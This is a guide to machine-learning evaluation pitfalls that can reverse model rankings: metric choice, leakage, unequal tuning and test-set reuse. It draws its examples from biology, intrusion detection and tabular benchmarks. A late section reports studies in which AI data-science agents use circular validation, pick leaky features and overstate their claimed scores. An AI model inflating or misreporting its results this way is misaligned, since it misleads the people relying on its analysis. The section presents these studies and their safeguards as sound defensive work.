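*The Metric Picks the Winner* (Bisht and Agarwal, 2026) documents a ranking reversal caused by the metric alone. The contest task was to predict how one type of human immune cell responds to drugs with unfamiliar chemical structures. Bisht and Agarwal lacked the contest's official weights at first, so they weighted each gene by the inverse of its variance, which gives the most weight to genes that vary least. They later rescored the same kinds of models with the official metric, which uses the weights from Mejia and colleagues. Lower scores are better.

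| Model | Inverse-variance error | Official weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1st) | 0.5126 (5th) |
| Deep network | 0.1113 (2nd) | 0.4977 (1st) |
| Deep network with data on similar drugs | 0.1123 (3rd) | 0.5008 (2nd) |
| Linear model, chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4th) | 0.5109 (4th) |
| Mean of training drugs | 0.1155 (5th) | 0.5390 (6th) |
| Average of similar drugs | 0.1166 (6th) | 0.5105 (3rd) |

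The linear model that used structural fingerprints, which list the chemical fragments in a molecule, fell from first place to fifth. Its error on the official metric was 0.012 higher than the second deep network's, a statistically significant difference across 5,611 drugs.

The gaps behind this reversal are fairly small. The best deep network's official error was 3% lower than that of the linear model with fingerprints and 8% lower than the mean baseline's. Both linear models and both deep networks beat the mean baseline on both metrics, so the choice of metric affected which model ranked best but not whether the models had learned anything. Bisht and Agarwal scored the deep networks on two of the five parts of the data under the official metric and on all five under the other, so the two columns are slightly less comparable.

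### Where the two sides agree

By late 2025 the two sides agreed about some of the metrics. In their talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) accepted that systematic differences from control cells improve the mean baseline's score when researchers measure changes from control. Viñas Torné and colleagues, working independently of both groups, reached the same conclusion on ten datasets. Using a stricter method that focuses on effects specific to each gene, they still found that responses to unseen gene changes were hard to predict, although some models partly recovered the effects of groups of functionally related genes.

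Mejia and colleagues' results also show how hard this task is. When they retrained GEARS to minimise weighted error, its predictions improved greatly for pairs of familiar genes but less for unfamiliar genes. On unfamiliar genes, GEARS overtook the mean baseline when they limited the test to the 5% of experiments with the most responding genes.

The main disagreement is over which errors should count. Weighted error suits a biologist who wants to know which genes respond most distinctively. But gene A had a weight of 0 in the example, so a model could have predicted an activity of 20 for it without penalty. With thousands of genes, the weights of unaffected ones are rarely exactly 0, but they can be so small that false predictions of a response barely raise the error. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze raise a similar objection to scoring only the most responsive genes, which leaves out the genes that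 a model should predict won't respond. Equal weights penalise these false predictions, but noise can then hide the real responses.

The dispute remains open. In *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) still conclude that foundation models often fail to beat simpler methods, and they call for more clarity about what to measure and which baselines to use. A direct test would compare current networks with the additive and linear baselines on new experiments, using metrics both sides agreed on in advance.

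### Preventing a convenient choice of metric

Anyone who chooses a metric after seeing the results can choose one that favours the model they prefer. If two models are equally good, the chance that a given one leads on at least one of 13 unrelated metrics is 1 − 0.5¹³, or more than 99.9%. Real metrics overlap, so the true chance is lower but can still be high. *Diversity by Design* comes mostly from researchers at a company, Shift Bioscience, and another contributor, Bo Wang, helped create scGPT, one of the deep networks in the dispute. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber have developed a linear method for analysing single-cell data. These connections are reasons to want a rule for choosing metrics that doesn't depend on trust, though they don't show that anyone chose a metric unfairly.

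Calibration provides part of such a rule, because researchers can check the controls without running any of the competing models. There is also evidence that weighted metrics don't automatically favour deep networks. On the pairs dataset, GEARS trained with ordinary squared error had a median weighted *R²* of −0.07. A perfect prediction scores 1 on this scale and the mean baseline always scores 0 or slightly below, so the network showed no sign of useful learning. After training with the weighted error, it scored 0.56. Some of that gain is expected, because the training now optimised what the metric measured, but GEARS's unweighted correlation across the responsive genes also improved.

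Passing the calibration test does not make a metric the right one. Several metrics may separate the controls well and still rank the models differently. Researchers can limit their freedom to choose among them by working in this order:

1. Write down what decision the predictions will support and which mistakes would be costly.
2. Choose a main metric that reflects those costs, along with the negative and positive controls.
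3. Score only the controls, using validation data, and replace the metric if it can't separate them.
4. Fix the metric, the controls and the number of runs, then score the models on the test data.
5. Report every metric that passed, including those on which the preferred model lost.

Attack detection needs several negative controls because metrics have different weaknesses. Useful negative controls include random alarms at several rates, an alarm that never stops, and a score based only on the size of the readings. A positive control could be the true attack periods delayed by one minute, which is about the best a real detector could realistically do.

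For a water plant, a suitable metric might be the share of attacks detected within five minutes, with a limit of two false alarms a day. If the sensors report once a second, a program that raises alarms on 5% of steps produces about 4,300 a day. It would far exceed the limit, even though point adjustment can give it a high score.

A biologist who can study only 20 genes after each experiment could count how many of a model's top 20 actually respond. The mean baseline should stay in this comparison, because some of its top 20 genes, which are the same every time, may respond in most experiments. If the biologist instead wants to know how fast the altered cells will multiply, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest predicting this directly. The shared stress response could matter a great deal for growth, so an accurate average might be a useful prediction.

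## Rerun the comparison and judge whether the ranking changed

The earlier checks produce a list of possible faults. Finding out whether any of them put the wrong model first requires running the comparison again. A changed ranking doesn't prove that a fault was responsible, because two models with similar scores often swap places by chance.

### Reproducing the reported result

The first rerun should keep every fault from the original analysis. If it gives roughly the published scores, later changes come from the corrections. If it doesn't, the rerun already differs from the original in some unknown way, such as the dataset version or a software default, and that difference is easy to mistake for the effect of a correction.

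Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, used a public dataset of 400 patients on which an earlier study had reported about 98.3% accuracy for XGBoost. Their own XGBoost averaged 96.8% with all preprocessing fitted only on training data. Leakage in the earlier study could explain the gap, but so could other differences, because the earlier paper left out details they needed to copy its method exactly. So they built leaky versions of their own pipelines, changing only which records the preprocessing used. Average accuracy changed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

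Both models should use the same splits and random seeds, before and after each correction. Some splits are easy for every model, and sharing them cancels out much of this variation. If two models' scores have standard deviations *s₁* and *s₂* and a correlation of *r*, then

*variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂*

Suppose each model's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across splits. If the models are scored on separate splits, their scores are uncorrelated and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If they are scored on the same splits and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. If a correction removes some test records, the researcher should score both the original and corrected versions on the records that remain.

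### Correcting one fault at a time

Suppose a decision tree beats a neural network when the test data contains copies of training records and the inputs are unscaled. The following invented table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, for every combination of corrections.

| | Raw inputs | Scaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies left in | Tree 92, network 84 | Tree 92, network 91 |
| Copies removed | Tree 85, network 80 | Tree 85, network 89 |

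Making both corrections at once fills in only the top-left and bottom-right cells. These show that the tree goes from 8 points ahead to 4 behind, but not how much each correction contributed to the change.

Each of the other two cells applies only one correction. Scaling alone cuts the tree's lead by 7 points, removing the copies alone cuts it by 3, and neither reverses the ranking by itself. Together they shift the lead by 12 points, 2 more than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction arises because removing the copies lowers the network's score less once its inputs are scaled. Removing the copies therefore accounts for 3 points of the shift if it comes first and 5 if it comes second.

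In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) report a real interaction between the choice of attack labels and the scoring rule. ThreaTrace, an intrusion detection system, raised 994 alarms about programs, files and network connections on one computer. Moon and colleagues calculated the precision of these alarms using two lists of attack labels and two scoring rules. The strict rule counts an alarm as correct only if the flagged item has an attack label. The lenient rule also counts an alarm as correct if the flagged item is within two steps of a labelled one.

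| Labels | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's own list | 0.007 | 0.938 |
| List from another detector, Orthrus | 0.009 | 0.037 |

Changing the labels raised precision slightly under the strict rule and cut it drastically under the lenient one, so how much the labels matter depends on the rule.

Testing every combination of five faults takes 32 runs. Correcting each fault alone in the original version, then putting each fault back alone in the fully corrected version, takes only 12 runs, including the two starting points. One extra run can be enough, as when Moczkodan and Ragab changed the padding on CIC-IDS2017 but kept the original split.

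### Equal tuning

Most models have settings that someone must choose before training, such as the depth of a tree or the learning rate of a network. Trying more values usually finds better ones, so a model that gets more attempts has an advantage.

Suppose two models are equally good, and each model's accuracy across its possible settings follows a bell curve with a mean of 84% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected accuracy is 84% for a single random setting, 87.1% for the best of 10, and 89.0% for the best of 100. A researcher who tries 100 settings for one model and only one for the other creates a false lead of 5 points without any leakage. In practice the lead would usually be smaller, because default settings tend to be better than random ones.

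Models given the same number of tuning attempts may not be tuned equally. One attempt may take seconds for a tree and hours for a large network, and a model with a single setting may stop improving after ten attempts. Researchers should therefore report both the number of attempts and the computing time.

The search method affects the comparison too. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) compared several methods for tuning boosted trees on 59 datasets. With the same budget, SMAC, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next, clearly beat the others on average, including random search. Tuning one model with SMAC and the other with random search would therefore favour the first, even with equal budgets.

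### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation gives an optimistic score if the same folds are used both to choose the settings and to measure the result. Nested cross-validation separates these steps by holding out test records in an outer loop and choosing the settings in an inner loop that uses only the remaining records.

```
for each outer fold:
    test  = records in this fold
    train = records in all other folds

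    for each model:
        for each setting:
            score the setting by cross-validation within train
        refit the model on train with its best setting
        record its score on test
```

Yang and Zhao's study shows how optimistic inner-loop scores were in one small dataset. They tested 54 candidate pipelines that kept all the patients, each combining a way of filling in missing values, a choice of features and a type of model. With 15 outer folds and 15 inner folds, this required 54 × 15 × 15, or 12,150, fits before the final refits. The chosen pipelines averaged 99.4% in the inner loop and 98.5% in the outer loop, so the inner scores were about 0.9 percentage points too high.

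The procedure chose nine different pipelines across the 15 outer folds, so the 98.5% is an estimate for the whole process of choosing and fitting a pipeline, not for any single pipeline. To compare a simple model with a complex one, researchers can run this process separately for each and compare the outer scores fold by fold.

### Telling a reversal from noise

Suppose ten random 80/20 splits give the simple model an average lead of 0.8 points, and that the lead has a standard deviation of 1.2 points between splits. The usual paired *t*-test divides the average lead by its standard error:

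*t = 0.8 ÷ (1.2 × √(1/10)) = 2.1*

This formula treats the ten splits as independent experiments. But any two of the training sets share about 80% of their records, so a few unusual records can influence most of the results. In *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003), Nadeau and Bengio correct for this by adding the ratio of test records to training records:

*t = 0.8 ÷ (1.2 × √(1/10 + 20/80)) = 1.1*

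With ten splits, *t* must exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. Neither value does, although the uncorrected one is close (*p* = 0.06, compared with 0.29 after correction). The corrected 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.8 to 2.4 points, so either model could be better.

The difference between the uncorrected and corrected *t* grows with the number of splits. If 100 splits gave the same average and standard deviation, the uncorrected *t* would rise to 6.7, even though the researcher had collected no new data. The corrected *t* would be only 1.3. The correction is approximate, and it does not show how the models would compare on a different dataset.

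With a single test set, the useful evidence is in the records that only one model gets right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 records, only the simple model is right on 40 and only the complex model on 25. The simple model leads by 1.5 points. McNemar's test gives

*z = (40 − 25) ÷ √(40 + 25) = 1.9*

This is just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the records come in related groups, such as attack bursts, the real uncertainty is larger.

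A *strict reversal* occurs when the lead changes sign after a correction. Two models *tie* when the lead is no larger than a margin that the researcher sets beforehand. For more than two models, Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If *d* is the number of places each of *n* models moves, then

*ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If two neighbours swap places in a list of eight, *ρ* is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (8 × 63), or 0.976, whether the swap is at the top or the bottom. A high rank correlation therefore does not guarantee that the winner stayed the same.

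### How often errors change rankings

Upendra and colleagues planted answer-revealing columns in linked database tables and compared four model variants with a baseline version on 13 tasks. They tested four arrangements of the leaky columns, for a total of 4 × 13 × 4 = 208 comparisons. In 116 of these, the models tied with or without the leak. In 32 of the other 92 (35%), the ranking with the leak was the reverse of the ranking without it.

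Some of the reversals were tiny. One variant went from 0.013 behind the baseline in macro-F1 to 0.0003 ahead. If a reversal counts only when both leads exceed 0.005, 24 reversals remain, and 20 remain at a margin of 0.01. The total number of comparisons also shrinks as the margin grows, so dividing these counts by 92 would understate the rate.

Other reversals were large. On a task about clinical trial outcomes, the leak moved a network with eight message-passing layers from 0.142 below the four-layer baseline to 0.118 above it. The leak lowered the baseline's score by 0.144 and raised the deeper network's by 0.115.

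The researchers planted the leaks deliberately, all 32 reversals came from five tasks, and every comparison used the same baseline, so the 35% doesn't estimate how often leakage reverses published results. But 10 of 48 comparisons reversed when the leaky columns were one or two tables away from the records being predicted, even though the typical change in score was close to zero.

In the kidney disease study, a leak with a very small effect also changed which pipeline ranked first. Yang and Zhao tested 81 pipelines, including some that discarded incomplete records. The rank correlation between the leaky and clean results was 0.952, but a different pipeline came first among those that kept every patient. The new winner used the same features and the same random forest model as the old one, and differed only in how it filled missing values.

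This reversal is weak evidence about which model is better. The best pipelines for each choice of features were within 0.7 points of one another, or about two patients out of 280. Changing the random seed had a similar effect without any leak. With two of three other seeds, the original winner fell to sixth among the pipelines that used the same kind of features.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found much more stable rankings. They compared eight neural networks on each of five image and text benchmarks. Each network had 30 runs per benchmark, with 30 random hyperparameter settings per run, which made 36,000 trained models in total. In each run, they picked one model by validation score and one by test score from the same 30 models, so only the selection rule differed.

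Choosing on the test data raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When every network had this advantage, the top network stayed the same on all five benchmarks. The full ranking was identical on three of them, and two adjacent networks swapped places on each of the other two. When only one network at a time had the advantage, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one other.

Two language models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, show the difference. The task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

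| Chosen on test data | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.23% | 85.96% | DeBERTa by 0.27 |
| RoBERTa only | 86.23% | 87.13% | RoBERTa by 0.90 |
| Both | 87.22% | 87.13% | DeBERTa by 0.09 |

Choosing on the test data added about 1.0 point to DeBERTa's score and 1.2 to RoBERTa's. When both models had this advantage, RoBERTa's extra 0.2 points were too few to overcome DeBERTa's lead.

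The three studies are compatible because a false win depends on the difference in bias between the models and on the true lead, and the studies differ in both. Upendra and colleagues' leak raised some scores and lowered others, so it could overturn large leads. Leaked preprocessing hardly changed the kidney disease results, but the leading pipelines were almost tied, so even a small bias could change their order. Choosing on the test data helped all of Fregonara and colleagues' networks by similar amounts, so the difference in bias was small.

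Their result may not carry over to a comparison between a simple model and a complex one. The networks on each benchmark had the same settings to tune and the same number of attempts. A network can gain a point or two from tuning on the test data, but a plain average gains nothing because it has no settings to tune.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

Researchers have argued for years about whether boosted trees or neural networks are better for tabular data (data in rows and columns). Differences in tuning make the older evidence hard to interpret. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 earlier benchmarks. Among those that tuned their models and reported a limit, it ranged from 30 to 1,000 settings per model. Nine of the 13 chose settings with a single validation set. *OmniTabBench* (2026) adds that earlier studies used different collections of data, which were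 limited in size and variety.

TabArena tested most of its 16 models with one default and 200 random settings. Within each of 9 or 30 outer test splits, it used eight-fold cross-validation to choose among those settings. It kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets it examined, rejecting those that were duplicates, too small or unsuitable for a random split.

With ordinary tuning, which keeps each model's best setting, the boosted-tree method CatBoost ranked first. When the researchers instead averaged the predictions from several settings of each model, using validation data to choose the weights, CatBoost fell to fourth. The top three were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and another boosted-tree method, LightGBM.

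The tuning budget was the same both times, so unequal tuning can't explain the change. The ranking without averaging is more useful for someone who wants one fast model, while the ranking with averaging is more useful for someone who wants the highest accuracy and can accept slower predictions.

The choice of validation method also affected the ranking. With a single validation set instead of cross-validation, every model did worse, and the ranking favoured models that already averaged several versions of themselves. A benchmark can therefore favour some models even when it gives every model the same number of attempts.

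TabPFNv2, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, led by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it. A complex model can therefore do best even with little training data if it has already learned from other data. Some of TabArena's creators also helped develop TabPFNv2 or RealMLP, but they published their code and results so that others can check them. Their findings apply to data suited to random splits and don't show which kind of model handles changes over time better.

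Fair tuning takes a lot of computing time. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, allowed up to 100 settings beyond the default for 21 of its 23 models. One of the two exceptions was a plain linear model. Tuning and refitting the chosen models took 95% of the main benchmark's roughly 5,300 hours of computing.

### A simple detector under audit

Provenance-based intrusion detection systems look for attacks in a graph of activity on a computer, such as which program started another or read a file. Many use graph neural networks, which combine information from connected items. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading systems in one framework to test them under the same conditions. They identified nine shortcomings that hindered practical use and concluded that most of the systems were needlessly complex. A simple neural network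 achieved state-of-the-art detection on five of seven datasets from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and was lighter and faster.

The simple network, Velox, uses one linear layer to process a description of each program, file or connection. It learns to predict the type of each event, such as reading a file, and flags items whose events it predicts badly. Orthrus, a more complex system, learns the same task but adds a memory of past events and a graph neural network.

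Moon and colleagues later audited this comparison. The framework had saved each model at several stages of training and reported the stage with the best test score. They trained each detector 40 times on each of two DARPA recordings, then compared picking the stage by test score with always using the final stage. The scores below summarise how many attack campaigns a detector finds at different levels of precision, where 1 is perfect.

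| Recording | Detector | Best stage on test data | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| CADETS | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Choosing the stage on the test data had nearly doubled the scores, but it didn't change the ranking. Velox led on THEIA and Orthrus led on CADETS under both rules. A rough calculation from the reported intervals puts Velox's final-stage lead at about 2.4 standard errors and Orthrus's at about 1.8, so Velox's lead is better established. The repeated runs matter because, as *PIDSMaker* (2026) points out, results in this field can vary greatly between random seeds, yet most studies report a single run. But all 40 runs used the same recording, so they can't show how the detectors would compare on another computer.

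The audit also found a bug in Velox. The code added two copies of an item's features in the same place and then divided by the wrong count. For an item with features *x* that was the target of *d* events in a batch, the result was

*(x + d × x) ÷ d = (1 + 1/d) × x*

A feature of 1.0 became 2.0 if the item was the target of one event and 1.5 if it was the target of two. Velox's linear layer therefore received information about the graph that it was not supposed to have. The bug weakens Bilot and colleagues' evidence for their conclusion that detection "does not require modeling graph patterns".

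The practical result held up better, and Velox is a serious competitor to the graph network, although it does not win everywhere. The table already uses the corrected version of Velox, which still beat Orthrus on THEIA. Orthrus leads on CADETS only when both detectors use the same word-based descriptions of programs and files. With descriptions based on file paths, the corrected Velox scored 1.00 on CADETS. On newer recordings, Velox scored 0.275 against 0.003 for Orthrus on one DARPA host and 0.288 against 0.236 on another, although each result rests on only five runs.

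An even simpler baseline could test whether detecting the attacks in these recordings requires a trained model. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) includes a rule that flags any program whose name or file path did not appear in the training data. An attacker could evade it by using programs already on the computer. If the rule did as well as both Velox and Orthrus on a recording, that recording would be a poor test of which one is better at detecting attacks.

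## Build safeguards into the pipeline and the report

Rerunning a finished comparison requires the original code, data and settings, some of which readers often lack. Researchers starting a new study can prevent many of the same errors by how they write the code, store the test data and describe the work.

### Pipeline objects

A pipeline object combines the preprocessing steps and the model so that software handles them as a single model. The first version below, written for the Python library scikit-learn, does not use a pipeline. It scales the features, keeps the 20 most closely related to the label, and then cross-validates a nearest-neighbours model.

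```
# Wrong: both steps use all the records
X2 = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)
X3 = SelectKBest(k=20).fit_transform(X2, y)
cross_val_score(KNeighborsClassifier(), X3, y, cv=5)
```

The selection uses the labels of every record, including those in the test folds. In Sharma's experiments, this mistake favoured nearest neighbours over random forests. The second version does the same work inside a pipeline.

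```
# Right: every fold refits both steps
model = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(),
                      SelectKBest(k=20),
                      KNeighborsClassifier())
cross_val_score(model, X, y, cv=5)
```

For each fold, `cross_val_score` fits a fresh copy of the whole pipeline on the other four folds. The score now measures the whole procedure, so the 20 chosen features may differ between folds. Placing the pipeline inside a grid search, and the grid search inside `cross_val_score`, gives nested cross-validation. Oversampling needs a different pipeline class because scikit-learn's cannot add records. The companion library imbalanced-learn has one that oversamples during fitting but not during prediction.

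The remedy takes a few lines, yet Roy notes that published code rarely includes it.

An easy test of the whole procedure is to shuffle all the labels before any other step, rerun everything, and repeat this several times. No model can predict random labels, so an average ROC-AUC well above 0.5 means labels are leaking. The first version above would fail this test if *X* had many columns. But the test misses copied records and label proxies, because shuffling gives copies different labels and breaks the link between a proxy and the label.

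Pipelines miss the same two faults. If a column spells zero differently for attacks and normal traffic, the pipeline will encode it faithfully in every fold. Related records also need a separate instruction, since `cv=5` takes no account of which flows came from the same attack burst. The default score for a classifier is accuracy, which a switched-off detector can win. One more line deals with the last two problems, provided that someone has recorded the bursts:

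```
cross_val_score(model, X, y, groups=burst,
                cv=GroupKFold(5), scoring="f1_macro")
```

A pipeline also cannot correct errors made before the data file was saved. Two of the civil war studies used a dataset in which an earlier team had filled in missing values using the test outcomes, so even a perfect pipeline would not have corrected their results.

### Sealed test data

Sealing the test data means storing it where the model builders cannot read it, and scoring only finished models. Even then, information about the test data leaks through the scores whenever a team uses them to choose the next model. DataEval's documentation therefore recommends setting a limit on the number of evaluations in advance and replacing the test data periodically.

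A log makes such a budget enforceable. Each entry should give the date, the exact versions of the code and data, the reason for the evaluation and the score. The number of entries also lets a reader judge how much luck the best score might contain. Suppose several models all have a true accuracy of 85% and the test set has 1,000 records. The standard deviation of each measured accuracy is

*√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) = 0.011*, or 1.1 points

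If the models' errors were independent, the best of three would score about 1 point too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.8 points too high. Successive versions of a model usually make many of the same errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. Without a log of how many models were tested, nobody can tell which figure is closer.

DataEval also cites the "reusable holdout", a method by Dwork and colleagues (2015) that automates part of this control. A program compares the model's training score with its score on the sealed data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the sealed data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the sealed score with some noise added.

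Reusing a test set does not always do much damage. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image collection that researchers had used to score models for years, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and Recht and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images. All the models were image classifiers that had been through similar development, so any bias from reuse probably affected them alike. Comparing a plain average that someone scores once with the hundredth version of a network is riskier, because the two have not been through similar development.

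### Software that searches code for leaks

A static analyser reads code without running it and traces each variable back to its source. In the wrong version above, it would find that the training and test folds both come from `X3` and that `X3` comes from a step fitted to all the records.

Yang and colleagues measured how well this works in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022). Notebooks are documents, widely used by data scientists, that mix code, results and text. The analyser ran successfully on 94 of 100 notebooks that the researchers had labelled by hand. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were right, a precision of 97.6%. It found 40 of the 59 leaks in the notebooks, a recall of 67.8%, though with so few leaks the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 78%. A warning is therefore nearly always worth acting on, but a clean result is weak reassurance because the analyser missed about a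 third of the leaks.

The analyser flagged 29.6% of notebooks in a much larger public collection. The rate was 20.9% among popular notebooks and 16.2% among tutorials, which people copy. Notebooks with a warning about repeated testing evaluated models on the same or related test data in 4.4 places on average.

These rates do not measure how many results were wrong. Scaling was among the most common sources of preprocessing leakage, yet leaked scaling had almost no effect in Sharma's benchmark. An analyser treats leaked scaling the same as leaked feature selection, which can reverse a ranking, so someone has to sort the warnings by likely effect.

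People can run notebook cells in any order, so a notebook that looks harmless may have caused leakage when its author ran it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes a method by Negrini and colleagues that turns the table operations from all the cells into a graph, in the order they ran.

Newer tools run the analysis inside the code editor. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a VS Code extension that checks for overlapping data, leaked preprocessing and repeated testing. The extension lists the cell, line and variable involved and offers a quick fix, or the user can ask an AI assistant for one. Its developers tried it on 31 annotated Python files that they had converted to notebooks. They did not measure its detection accuracy separately because they had built it on an existing analyser, so the 2022 figures remain the better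 guide to how many leaks such tools miss.

### Checklists and information sheets

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from the previous decade's leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and "data snooping", their term for several kinds of leakage, in 73%. More than half had, at least in part, unsuitable performance measures, tests confined to the laboratory or an unrealistic model of the attacker. Later audits of intrusion datasets by Flood and colleagues, and of provenance-based detectors by Moon and colleagues, found the same kinds of faults.

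Readers often can't find these errors because papers leave out the details. Hayat and Magnier list questions that a methods section should answer, including how the researchers split the data, which records they used to fit the scaling, and whether they selected features before the split. Missing details also limited Hayat and Magnier's own review. They could establish that four of the first ten fraud-detection methods in their table had oversampled before splitting, but could only suspect it for three others.

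Kapoor and Narayanan identify eight types of leakage and propose model info sheets, on which researchers argue that each type is absent from their work. For example, researchers must explain why every feature would be available when the model makes a prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan report that nobody could have found the errors in the four civil war studies by reading the papers, and that info sheets would have made the leakage detectable in every case.

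This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the people who designed the sheets were applying them to errors they had already found. An author who does not know that filling gaps in the data can leak information from the test set might sincerely write that the test data were separate. The sheet would still help a reviewer, who could compare that claim with the code. A stronger test would give the sheet to only some authors, then have independent reviewers rerun both groups' code.

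REFORMS, a later checklist by Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers (2024), covers more of a study. Its 32 questions include ones on the study's goal, data quality, preprocessing, leakage, metrics and the limits of the findings, so unlike an info sheet, it can prompt authors to notice a badly chosen metric. Completing either form does not verify the answers, so authors should publish their code and evaluation log with the form.

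### AI agents that do the analysis

Many teams now give this work to AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own. An October 2026 study tested agents on 220 data science tasks. According to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a news digest with AI-written summaries, most solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Failures persisted with stronger models and more elaborate supporting software, and reported accuracy tended to be higher for solutions with leakage.

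*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives failure counts for a different set of tasks. Eight models each attempted 100 research tasks, and an analysis of each run counted only established failures, listing doubtful cases separately. Circular validation, a broader fault than data leakage, appeared in 552 of the 800 runs (69%), and overstated claims appeared in 625 (78%). The count for use of unvetted data ranged from 16 to 29 per model, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

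Leakage inflates scores, so choosing the pipeline with the highest score makes a leaky one more likely to be selected. Suppose an agent tries 20 equally good pipelines whose measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one has a leak that adds 3 points. Picking the highest score selects the leaky pipeline about 85% of the time, compared with 5% for picking at random.

An agent can introduce leakage without intending to. In *LeakBench* (2026), a study of agents that build models of patients' risks, pursuing the score alone pushed even an ordinary optimiser with no language model towards features that would not be available at the time of prediction. The language-model agents often chose such features too. *LeakBench* therefore adds a check that traces where each feature came from and fails any feature without that record.

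Clear instructions about the split also seem to help. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) compares the scores agents claimed with the scores they later got. The agents had to predict outcomes over 20 days, so the outcomes for neighbouring periods covered mostly the same days. Two periods that start five trading days apart, for example, share 15 of the 20 days. In 26 of the 28 runs that held out periods at random, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it later got. When the prompt included instructions to keep periods together and leave a gap before the validation data, no claimed score was more than 0.049 too high.

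Without that instruction, the choice of model mattered. Across seven other set-ups, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet held out random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Claude Opus in 5 and Claude Fable in none. Fable cost 15 times as much per run as Sonnet, so adding a sentence to the prompt may be a much cheaper safeguard than switching models. A trial that changed only that sentence would give firmer evidence.

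Scoring agents on hidden data exposes a bad validation split, because the inflated claim won't match the score on hidden data, but it doesn't expose a label proxy that is also in the hidden data. A hidden portion of Edge-IIoTset would have contained both spellings of zero, and a model that had learned the difference would still have scored 100%. Hidden data can also be unrepresentative. In the financial study, 96% of valid runs had negative scores on the practice leaderboard, yet 98% had positive scores in all four rounds that followed.

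A second agent can review the first agent's work. In *AdaPRA* (2026), the reviewer accepts a cross-validation score only after recomputing it from the true labels and the predictions of models that were not trained on the records they predicted. It also tests individual features for leakage. It can reject a submission for an unsound method but never because a better model was possible, so high accuracy cannot make up for an error. Recomputing the score catches misreported results, but duplicate records in different folds would inflate the recomputed score just as much as the original.

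Reviewers also need access to code and activity logs, not only the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines two automated research systems and reports that this access made failures much easier to detect. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose making reasonable changes to an analysis to see whether the agent can tell signal from noise. Giving the agent shuffled labels would be one simple test of this.

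### What to do first when time is short

Sealing the test data should come first, because nobody can undo having seen the scores. It takes minutes, although it leaves less data for training. Sealing a fifth of a 400-patient dataset gives a test set of only 80 patients, and a measured accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Nested cross-validation is usually better for a dataset this small.

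Training a small tree on each column, hashing the records and scoring a trivial prediction usually take less time than tuning one neural network, and these checks can reveal faults large enough to make a comparison meaningless. Grouping related records may take longer, because someone has to find out which flows came from the same attack or device.

Preprocessing steps that use labels deserve attention first because they usually inflate scores far more than steps that don't. A team correcting old code under a deadline can leave scaling until last if its dataset has many more records than features.

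Equal tuning and repeated runs take the most computing time. They matter most when the models' scores are close, so a team can postpone them until the quicker checks are done. If one model then leads by 15 points, a modest tuning search may be enough. If it leads by half a point, the team needs to either run the full procedure or report a tie.

### Checklist in the order of work

| Step | Symptom | Test | Fix |
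|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | Nobody can say what will be new in use | Write down what the model will know when it predicts | Choose the split and metric to match |
| 2. Audit the features | Even naive Bayes is almost perfect | Train a small tree on each column and on related groups | Repair or remove proxies |
| 3. Find copies | Nearest neighbours does surprisingly well | Hash the model's inputs, then search for near-copies | Put copies in one group |
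| 4. Split the data | Scores fall on new devices or later dates | Compare random, grouped and time splits | Hold out whole groups or later records |
| 5. Seal the test data | The team keeps the best of many test scores | Count the evaluations in the log | Get new test data, or report the count |
| 6. Preprocess | Models beat chance on shuffled labels | Refit every step within each fold and compare | Use a pipeline object |
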